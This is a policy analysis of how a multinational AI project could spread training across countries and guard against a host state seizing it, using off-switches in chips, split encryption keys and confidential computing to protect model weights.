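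Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known way to exchange updates less often in 2023, and called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and a few hundred. It then works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange:

**Shared change = average over all sites of (old weights − site's new weights)**

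Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and training moves it to 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at another. The average decrease is 0.15, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.85 at both sites. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which moves the weight a little further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. This gives a noticeably better model than averaging alone.

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this effect in a small language model using perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 in ordinary training, 35.4 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better score than ordinary training.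 Newer versions of the method may remove most of the penalty. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a 645-million-parameter model had a final error of 2.739 with ordinary training, 2.803 with DiLoCo and 2.741 with a variant called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes.

### How well the largest runs worked

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest globally distributed training run so far. A blockchain system rewarded participants for contributing computing power over ordinary internet connections to train a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. Avraham and colleagues trained a smaller model in a similar way, mostly on consumer graphics cards. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a version in which groups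 of chips don't wait for one another. The table also includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Who took part | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved nodes, with 8 chips each | Chips calculating 82.1% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at once, most with 8 chips | Chips calculating about 94.5% of the time |
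| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes over 40 days | 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | Up to 9 billion | Eight groups of Google's chips | Model quality about equal to ordinary training |

The percentages measure different things. The 94.5% for Covenant-72B is the share of time spent computing, since participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. It doesn't account for any training that was less useful because the copies of the model had drifted apart. The 63% for Pluralis-8B is the amount of text processed per unit of computing power, relative to a cluster of H100s, so it includes the slowdown from slow home connections and from nodes joining and leaving. A joint project should do better because it would have reliable data centres and fast private links.

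Nobody has published a run of this kind at close to frontier scale. Covenant-72B used around 160 chips at its peak, while Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. Covenant-72B's test scores were close to those of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. It scored slightly higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge (67.1 against 65.6) and lower on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for models with more than 100 billion parameters, well below the trillion in the example above.

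*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that follow-up research found DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow, and that it sometimes beats ordinary training. The paper also notes that DiLoCo works well when each site trains on a different kind of data, so members might be able to keep sensitive national data at home. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cautions that researchers had mostly compared raw prediction errors and had rarely checked how the models performed after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model useful. Douillard and colleagues have since reported no harm to later training, but on fairly small models.

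Commercial developers are already preparing to train across several sites. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes how Microsoft, Google and others are building linked data centres of about a gigawatt each. The group's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A joint project could use the same engineering across borders. It would lose some efficiency, though probably little if the links were good, and would take the risk of adopting the approach early.

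### What dispersal protects and what it doesn't

Spreading the data centres across countries protects the project well against a host that wants to stop it. Suppose eight equal sites in eight countries begin a six-month training run, and one host closes its site after two months. The other seven need about 4.6 months to do the remaining four months' work, so the run finishes roughly 17 days late. If one country hosted four of the eight sites and closed them all, the delay would be four months.

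The training software has to tolerate the loss of a site, because in ordinary synchronous training one missing site stops all the others. Douillard and colleagues designed software that keeps training when a site is lost. They simulated a system of 1.2 million chips with failures less than a minute apart, and found that eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the best version of ordinary training. The simulated chips came back after a while, whereas a hostile host's would not, but the remaining sites would continue in the same way.

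This design creates a new chokepoint, a central coordinator that holds the master copy of the weights, merges the updates and sends the result back to each site. Whoever controlled it could ignore one member's work or stop sending that member updates. The coordinator runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so a project could cheaply keep a spare in another country.

Spreading the data centres among several hosts does little to prevent any one of them from continuing alone, and may make this easier. In DiLoCo and similar training methods, every site has a complete copy of the model, so each of eight hosts would have one within reach. Avraham and colleagues avoid this by giving each participant only one part of the model, though their approach is somewhat less efficient.

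A host also needs enough compute to make its copy useful. Suppose a project has the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, half of them in the US. If the US left and kept its half, each side would need another 200,000 to get back to full speed. That is about 19% of the American compute counted in October 2025, but two and a half times all the compute counted in the rest of the G7, so the US could replace what it lost far sooner.

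The members could reduce a host country's advantage by limiting any one host's share of the data centres, or by putting the largest sites in countries with plenty of electricity and little AI compute of their own, such as Norway or Iceland. A small host would struggle to continue the project alone, but it would also struggle to resist pressure from a bigger state. SWIFT is based in Belgium, yet the US and its allies have used the network against other countries.

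### Inviolable premises and data embassies

A treaty can make a site inviolable, meaning local officials may not enter it without permission. CERN has this protection on both sides of the Franco-Swiss border. An EU protocol gives similar protection to the Union's property, which member states may not seize. This covers Jupiter, the German supercomputer mentioned earlier, because it belongs to an EU body called EuroHPC. However, a German research centre in Jülich runs the machine, so its owner does not control it day to day.

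The nearest precedent for computing is Estonia's data embassy. Estonia worried that an attack or invasion could destroy the records it needs to function as a state, so it decided to keep copies of the most important ones, including its population and land registers, abroad. The international convention on embassies did not clearly cover a room of servers, so Estonia and Luxembourg signed a separate treaty in 2017. The servers are in a data centre run by the Luxembourg state, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of it without Estonia's consent.

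The arrangement is sound, but nobody has tested it under pressure, and Luxembourg has very little reason to break it. Luxembourg would gain almost nothing from another country's land register, and Estonia has the originals at home. A frontier data centre would contain something the host badly wanted. It would also use hundreds of megawatts of the host's electricity, and a ban on entering the building does not oblige the host to keep the power on. Despite its legal protection, CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early in 2022 to save electricity during Europe's energy shortage.

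A better treaty would also cover utilities. The UN's 1947 agreement with the US on its New York headquarters requires American authorities, if public services are interrupted, to treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. A joint project could copy this clause and add a right for the other members to see the grid operator's records.

A determined government could still break the treaty. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's government then backed them. The International Court of Justice ruled for the US in May 1980, but the hostages did not go home until January 1981, after a negotiated settlement. Inviolability would be more useful against smaller intrusions, such as a police search, a creditor's claim or an official acting without the national leadership's support. EFAI's seven governments have not yet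 settled its legal structure, so they could still include this protection.

### Whether foreign shareholders could resist

Bostrom's model relies on property law. The host government would promise not to nationalise the AGI company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. He suggests putting these promises into laws and treaties, holding some intellectual property through overseas companies, and encouraging influential Americans to invest so that they would lose money if the government broke its word. He also thinks an AGI company would be more at risk of a broken promise than a defence contractor, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses elsewhere.

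American courts sometimes stop a seizure. In April 1952, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within eight weeks, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Foreign owners have much less protection when Congress does act. In 2024 it passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a year later ByteDance gave up control, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

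Shareholders might at least be compensated, since the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. The cost could make officials hesitate. If foreigners owned 30% of a company worth $4 trillion, the government would owe them $1.2 trillion for taking their shares. It could avoid most of that cost by leaving the shares alone and taking control in other ways. Bostrom notes that American regulators can already cap foreign ownership in sensitive companies and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Courts seldom award compensation for rules that leave an investment with much of its value.

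International arbitration would probably add little. Of the eight countries that would join the US as founders under Forethought's plan, only South Korea has a treaty that lets its investors take the US government to arbitration. Even after a clear win, investors can struggle to collect. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won an award of $50 billion in 2014, a decade after Russia auctioned off the company's main production business, and Russia still hasn't paid.

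Foreign shareholders would have a stronger position if some of the company's data centres were in their own countries, as Bostrom recommends. Their governments could then threaten to seize those sites if the US seized the company. The threat would be effective only if the sites could run a current model without help from headquarters. Its strength would therefore depend more on where the company kept the model weights than on who owned the shares.

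## Off switches in chips and data centres

A host state can stop a data centre by cutting its power. Its partners have no comparable way to stop the host from using a data centre it has seized. An off switch inside the chips could give them one, but whoever controls the switch could also shut down machines in other countries, including machines that the buyers paid for years ago.

No major chipmaker says it sells AI chips with an off switch. Researchers have published designs for one, and Nvidia already uses software that checks where some of its chips are.

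### A chip that needs permission to run

The simplest off switch would be a command sent over the internet, but anyone who had stolen a chip could unplug it from the network and never receive the command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps getting permission to run. It works like the handle that a train driver must keep holding down:

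1. The chip generates a long random number and sends it to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back as a licence.
3. The chip checks the signature using a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one.
4. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops computing when none is left.

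Because the chip generates a new number each time, a licence can't be reused. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a host that seized a site and had to restart the machines would need new licences immediately.

A single lock on each chip would be an obvious target, so Petrie wants thousands of small "security blocks" spread across it. Each would need a licence to do a small but necessary part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

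### FlexHEG and what exists so far

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both, along with the chip's memory, in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going in or out passes through the second processor, which could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a ban on exporting unencrypted weights. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase any secrets inside and permanently disable the chip.

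Several parties would control the second processor's software. Each update would need signatures from a set number of them, and the chip would stop working if it went too long without an update; the authors suggest three months. They recognise that the signers could use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. As a safeguard, owners could always go back to a basic version of the software, which might limit only how many chips can work together. The signers could then break up a large training cluster, but smaller groups of chips would keep running and might be able to serve a finished model to users.

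Petrie's embedded switch exists only as a design. In August 2024 the FlexHEG team was building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. The team did not intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements. It was confident that some version would work, but unsure whether it could be secure enough without making the chips much slower or more expensive. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

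Designing new chips takes years, and replacing the ones already in use takes longer. A joint project could avoid the second delay by buying only new chips, if a leading designer agreed to make them.

### Location checks arrive first

Location checks have advanced much faster than off switches because the US wants to stop chips being smuggled to China. Nvidia introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. In November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US would have to install it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the system covers more than 100,000 processors and will help Nvidia confirm their identity and location during US government inspections. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing.

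The system estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer than it is.

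Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require security checks on exported advanced chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose among several methods, including audits of the buyer's site and signals that a chip must respond to. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill specifies only "periodic" audits, which might give a buyer time to hide things.

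The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The bill had support from both parties in early December but had not become law, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

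Fleet Intelligence and the House bill would make it normal for chips abroad to report to an American company. Neither the bill nor Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, would switch off a chip, but a later law could add a shut-off to the same system. The bill covers only chips outside the US. If half of a joint project's chips were in the US, this would create a modest panopticon effect, because American officials could get location data on the other half while the other members would learn nothing about the American half.

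### Whoever signs has the leverage

In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, and nobody can change it after manufacture. Members that want a say in signing would have to negotiate it before production starts. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options.

If the US, where the leading chip designers are based, alone held the signing key, each chip sale would give it leverage for as long as the buyer used the chip. A member that can't buy new chips falls behind over years, but one whose chips needed a new licence every week could lose all its compute within a week. Stockpiling chips or spreading data centres across eight countries wouldn't help, because every chip would still need a US licence.

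Petrie suggests that licences could eventually apply only to particular model weights or approved tasks, and that the blocks could keep a record of what each chip computed. A government that signed such licences would also learn a lot about its partners' research. FlexHEG is meant to prevent this by letting owners review everything the second processor sends out.

Governments are already wary of foreign off switches. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch and argued that they should not have one. An ally asked to rely on a key held in Washington would have similar reasons to worry, even if it trusted the current administration.

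If several members shared the key, the same mechanism could protect them from a host. The host could still seize the building, but the chips would stop when their licences ran out. The US has used coded locks in a similar way since the 1960s to protect the nuclear bombs it keeps at allies' air bases. Most analysts think it stores some of these bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the base's mains power and arrested its Turkish commander. Anyone who had taken the bombs would still have needed the codes to use them.

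Chips would need new licences every few days, so their key holders could interrupt ordinary work at any time, whereas the locks on the bombs do not affect daily life at the base.

### Vetoes among nine members

Nine founders could share a signing key so that a set number of them must sign each licence. The project would stop if too many refused. This table shows how many allies a host would need, either to stop the whole project by refusing licences or to keep running a site it had seized.

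| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals that stop the project | Allies a host needs to stop it | Allies a host needs to run a seized site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

If all nine members must sign, any one of them can stop the project by refusing. If five must sign, stopping it takes five refusals, so a host would need four allies. The last two columns always add up to eight, so any rule that makes it harder for a host to stop the project also makes it easier for the host to run a seized site. When five signatures are required, the host needs four allies to do either.

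Nine vetoes would also make it likely that the project is stopped by mistake or through coercion. Suppose each member independently has a 2% chance per year of refusing for one of these reasons. If one refusal is enough to stop the project, the chance of a shutdown is about 17% a year and 60% over five years. If it takes five refusals in the same year, the chance is less than one in two million a year. The real risk of five refusals would be higher, because a powerful state might put pressure on several members at once.

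These rules apply only to the switch, since a host needs no allies to cut the power to its own sites.

### Forethought's two variants

Forethought's main proposal gives the leaders of all nine founding states access to kill switches, but does not specify how many must act together. If one is enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project alone. The US could also switch off the half of the project outside its territory, so a safeguard meant to restrain the US would increase its power. The proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to agree before the model weights can be decrypted. If shutting down the chips also took six of the nine, the US would need three other founders on its side to keep a seized site running.

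In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought concedes that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". It suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own, at any time, if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A panicked or coerced government could then do only limited damage, and would lose its own property. But destroyed chips cannot be switched back on after a misunderstanding, so members might hesitate to use this power even when they had good reason.

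How well this would restrain the US depends on the size of the fractions, which Forethought doesn't give. If they matched the founders' equity (52% for the US and 15% for the other eight together), the US would own about 78% of the chips. Even if all the others destroyed theirs, a six-month training run would take the US less than eight months. If each founder owned an equal ninth, the same run after the same destruction would take four and a half years. The US would probably find the first split much easier to accept, but that split would give the others little protection.

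The location of each member's chips also matters. If the US owned all the chips on its own territory and none elsewhere, the other members could destroy only chips that the US had not seized. To deter a takeover, they would need to own a large share of the chips inside American data centres.

### Hacking, tampering and refusal

A hacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the switch would no longer protect anyone. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently. Backup copies reduce the second risk but give thieves more copies to steal. Splitting the key reduces both risks. Under a five-of-nine rule, a thief would need five members' pieces, and the project could still use the key if four pieces were lost. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not affect them all.

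Longer licences would help the project survive a network failure. Petrie suggests making them last for days, long enough to restore contact by satellite or send a courier with a storage device. But a host that seized a site could keep using it until the licences expired. If chips needed a new authorisation only every three months, as in the FlexHEG example, the host might complete half of a six-month training run.

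A host would also physically possess the chips and could try to disable the switch. Petrie designed his blocks mainly to resist a secret private group with about $1 billion. He treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, but argues that the state would have to alter thousands of tiny circuits on each of thousands of chips. This sounds slow and expensive, but nobody has tested it on a real chip.

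The US would be harder to guard against than other hosts, because American companies design most of the chips and the government could order them to include a secret way around the switch. Petrie recommends auditing the finished design and taking apart a random sample of chips to look for changes. FlexHEG's design would be open source so that every member could examine it. Both checks would have to happen before the members relied on the switch.

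The US might refuse to join if foreign governments could disable chips on its soil. Forethought suggests offering it separate ownership. Another option is the five-signature rule, which would prevent a few small members from stopping the project. The rule would also give the US some of what it wants from location checks, since a project chip smuggled to a forbidden buyer would stop working once its licence expired. These arguments might persuade an administration worried mainly about smuggling, but probably not one that expected to reach AGI without partners.

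Even a perfect off switch would stop only the chips that contain it. A host with a usable copy of the model weights could move that copy to machines without the switch.

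## Who holds the model weights

Copying a trained model takes minutes. Frontier developers keep the size of their models secret, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, is a useful stand-in. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry them to another country in about 11 minutes.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Theft of weights is also harder for a state to notice than the loss of a building, because the owner still has the original and may never find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented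 theft of weights up to December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because thefts can go undetected.

A thief can also run a stolen model, fine-tune it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a processor's memory. Sixteen graphics processors can run Llama 3.1 405B and produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Meta's figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Any of Forethought's nine founders could obtain 16 processors. Serving a whole country or training a better model takes far more processors, so a copy lets a member continue alone only if the member also has enough compute.

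Legal ownership of the weights would not much help members who do not hold them. AI laboratories protect their work mainly through trade secrets rather than patents, as Abecassis and colleagues note, and a court cannot restore secrecy once it is lost.

### One holder, nine holders or a split key

The simplest arrangement is sole custody, in which one member keeps the only copy. That member controls a chokepoint, since it can keep using the model alone while refusing to share it with the others.

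A project could instead give every member a full copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project that would securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, which would adapt the model and offer access to it there. Abecassis and colleagues also mention releasing the model openly. Open release would settle the members' disputes over who holds the weights, but it would also give the model to every other state.

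Giving each partner a full copy of the weights removes the chokepoint, but it also makes it easier to leave the project, mainly for the US, which has the most compute to continue on its own.

Under split custody, the project encrypts the weights and divides the key among the members. The table compares the three arrangements for nine members, with a key that any six of them can use together.

| | One member has the only copy | Every member has a copy | Six of nine must unlock it |
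|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the others the model | The holder | Nobody | Any four members |
| Who can use it alone | The holder | Any member with enough compute | Nobody, while it stays locked |
| Where a thief could get all of it | One place | Nine places | Wherever it runs |
| What happens if one site burns down | The model may be lost | Eight copies remain | The model survives if six pieces of the key do |

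### How to split a secret

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret among several holders, and Forethought suggests it in a footnote. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. It works modulo 11, meaning that it divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainder. Each member gets one point on the line:

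- At x = 1, 7 + 3 = 10, so the first member's share is 10.
- At x = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- At x = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

If the first two members meet, they see that the line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2. Its slope is therefore −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The first member learns nothing about the secret from its own share. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line fits both that secret and the member's point, and all 11 secrets are equally likely. A six-of-nine scheme works the same way but uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems replace 11 with a number dozens of digits long.

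In practice the project would encrypt the weights and split only the key among its nine members. Each share is as long as the secret being split, so splitting the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would produce nine files of 810 gigabytes each, while a typical key is only 32 bytes. Every member could store the whole encrypted model, which is useless without the key, so none could hold up the project by deleting the only copy.

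Members can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If they add 4x to the line above, it becomes 7 + 7x, and the new shares are 3, 10 and 6. A thief who combined the first member's old share (10) with the second member's new one (10) would get a flat line and the wrong secret, 10. Replacing the shares protects the project against a thief who collects them over several years, provided the members erase the old ones.

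Someone still has to create the key, and that person could keep it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to avoid this. Each site in turn contributes to a joint key for encrypting data but keeps its own part of the decryption key, so nobody has the whole decryption key. In the demonstration, every site must help decrypt, which would give each of the nine founders a veto over decryption.

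Split keys already work across borders. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses a master key to prove that the top level of the address system is genuine. Seven people from different countries hold pieces of a second key, which unlocks the backups, and any five of them can restore the master key if ICANN loses it. But ICANN keeps the working master key at two secure sites, both in the US, and the foreign key holders could not physically stop someone who seized those sites.

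### What the founders could do with their pieces

Forethought would split the weights this way "if technically feasible". Under its two-thirds rule, any six founders could unlock the model and any four could prevent them from doing so, as with a six-signature off switch. The US could not unlock the model or prevent its unlocking alone, and the other eight founders could unlock it without the US.

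Splitting the ability to unlock the model among the founders works only if they hold equal pieces. If the pieces were proportional to the founders' equity, the US could unlock the model by itself. The US might well ask for that arrangement, since it would be paying most of the costs.

A refusal also has less effect on weights than on chip licences, which members would have to renew every few days. Once six founders have unlocked a model and a data centre has loaded it, the other three cannot lock it again, even if some of the six change their minds. Four founders can only block the next unlocking. The split key therefore protects a new model well until its first use, and after that mainly protects the backups.

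### Weights have to be readable to run

A processor normally needs the weights in readable form to do its calculations. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that ordinary security is not enough, because operators have to decrypt the weights during use. ICANN takes out its master key for short ceremonies a few times a year, but a popular model would run day and night. With half the project's compute in the US, readable weights would be on machines there all the time.

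Serving users also spreads the weights widely. *CloakLM* notes that companies run models in rented and shared data centres in many places, and that the weights stay the same over millions of requests. An attacker therefore has many machines to target and plenty of time to do it.

Engineers have three main ways to protect weights in use. They can hide the weights from the machine's owner, split them into pieces that reveal nothing on their own and compute on those, or put different parts of the model in different countries.

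### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, a processor sets aside a protected area called an enclave. The processor encrypts the data the enclave stores in memory and stops other software from reading it, including software that the machine's owner controls.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a proof of concept, built with the start-up Mithril Security, for leasing a model to a borrower whom the owner does not trust. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how it works:

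1. The borrower starts a server with an Intel processor. Its enclave contains the agreed software but no model.
2. The enclave sends the custodian a signed report that identifies its hardware and software. This step is called attestation.
3. The custodian checks the report, sets up an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read, and sends the weights.
4. Before answering a query, the enclave asks the custodian whether the borrower has used up its quota.
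5. If the custodian shuts down its own server, the enclave stops answering.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model that screens chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute cautions that the system might not be ready for real use, because ordinary processors are slow and it still needed fixes against some hardware attacks.

The institute suggests that the US could lease its advanced models to allies this way. The allies could keep their data private, but the US could count their queries and cut off their access. A joint project could make the nine founders the custodian. Six of them would have to approve each release of the key, and all nine could inspect the enclave's software beforehand.

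The British AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried a similar arrangement for safety tests, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions, and neither could see the other's secrets. Both the model and the questions were publicly available stand-ins, and the model was GPT-2, from 2019. The test took under two hours once everything was in the enclave.

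Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared language models running on the same machine with and without protection. Protection reduced output by only 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still reported that Nvidia's protection for H100s worked with only one processor at a time, which is too few for a frontier model.

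Security is much more doubtful, especially against a host state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Researchers have published several such attacks, which use direct access to a machine to extract secrets from protected hardware. Gekker and colleagues add that the protection depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A host could take a server apart in its own laboratory, and would need only one successful attack to obtain the weights.

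The US would have another advantage. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages the keys behind attestation by default, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the US government ordered one of them to vouch for a fake enclave, the other founders would send the real weights to that enclave. Confidential computing would therefore protect the US from its partners' data centres better than it would protect the partners from American ones.

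Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device called a secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case, with no general-purpose software to attack. They think a finished module is probably several years away. It also would not stop a member who can query the model extensively from training another model to imitate the original's answers, producing a rough copy without access to the weights.

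Designers could also tie the weights to particular chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes models that run correctly only on a chip with the right physical fingerprint, and others whose weights are built permanently into the circuits. A host would find either kind hard to copy, but it could keep using the chips it had. With permanent weights, the project would also need new chips for every new version of the model.

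### Computing on pieces

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with a number that none of them knows. Suppose a weight is 7 and the arithmetic is again modulo 11. One country holds 4 and another holds 3, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each country doubles its own piece, giving 8 and 6. These add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 2. If each piece is random, neither country learns the weight.

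Secure multi-party computation would be close to ideal if it were fast enough, because nothing is ever decrypted in one place. But running a language model requires multiplying hidden numbers by each other and comparing them, and the parties must exchange messages for each of those steps. "PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes" (2023) reports that its system took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost two days. Later systems are faster, but nobody is known to run a frontier model this way.

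Accuracy is less of a problem. The split-key demonstration in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* used a related technique to fit a small statistical model of cancer survival directly on encrypted data from several sites. The results matched the ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. Members could use such methods now for small, sensitive calculations, such as combining medical statistics, but not for running the project's AI model.

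### Different layers in different countries

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, changes it and passes it to the next. If the US held the first half of the layers and the Netherlands held the second, neither would have a complete model.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and, for each token, passes 16,384 numbers from one layer to the next. At two bytes each, that is about 33 kilobytes each time the data crosses a border. Sending the token picked after the last layer back to the first layer adds only a few bytes.

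The delay depends mainly on distance. This table uses the same fibre speed as the location checks, 200 kilometres per millisecond, and assumes:

- 6,000 kilometres of cable each way between the US and the Netherlands;
- a 60,000-kilometre loop of cable through all nine founding countries;
- 25 milliseconds of computing per token, wherever it takes place;
- fast links with no queues.

| | One site | US and Netherlands | Nine founders |
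|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in each country | 126 | 63 | 14 |
| Data crossing borders per token | None | 33 KB | 262 KB |
| Network delay per token | None | 60 ms | 300 ms |
| Total time per token | 25 ms | 85 ms | 325 ms |
| 500-token answer | 13 seconds | 43 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 10,000-token answer | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 54 minutes |

Two countries could offer a usable service, though it would be slow for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. With nine countries, the service would be painfully slow. Engineers could reduce the delay by having a small model guess several tokens ahead, so that the large model checks them all in one trip. The computers could also work on other users' questions while they waited. The amount of data is manageable. A service generating a million tokens a second would send about 262 gigabits per second across each border,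 roughly a quarter of a 1-terabit link's capacity.

The weakness of this method is that a member may be able to replace the layers it lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* speculates about keeping just one layer in a monitored data centre, so that nobody could run the model unnoticed, but cautions that this layer would have to be very hard to reproduce. If the missing layer is in the middle, the member hosting the other layers sees the numbers sent to it and the numbers returned, and can train a substitute on them. Replacing half the model would be much harder, but might still cost much less than training a whole one. Nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

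Splitting the layers into nine separate shares also gives every country a veto, because the model cannot run without all nine. The project could avoid this by storing each layer in several countries. There are 126 ways to choose four countries out of nine, so the project could give each of the 126 layers to a different group of four. Any six countries together would then have every layer, while any five would lack exactly one.

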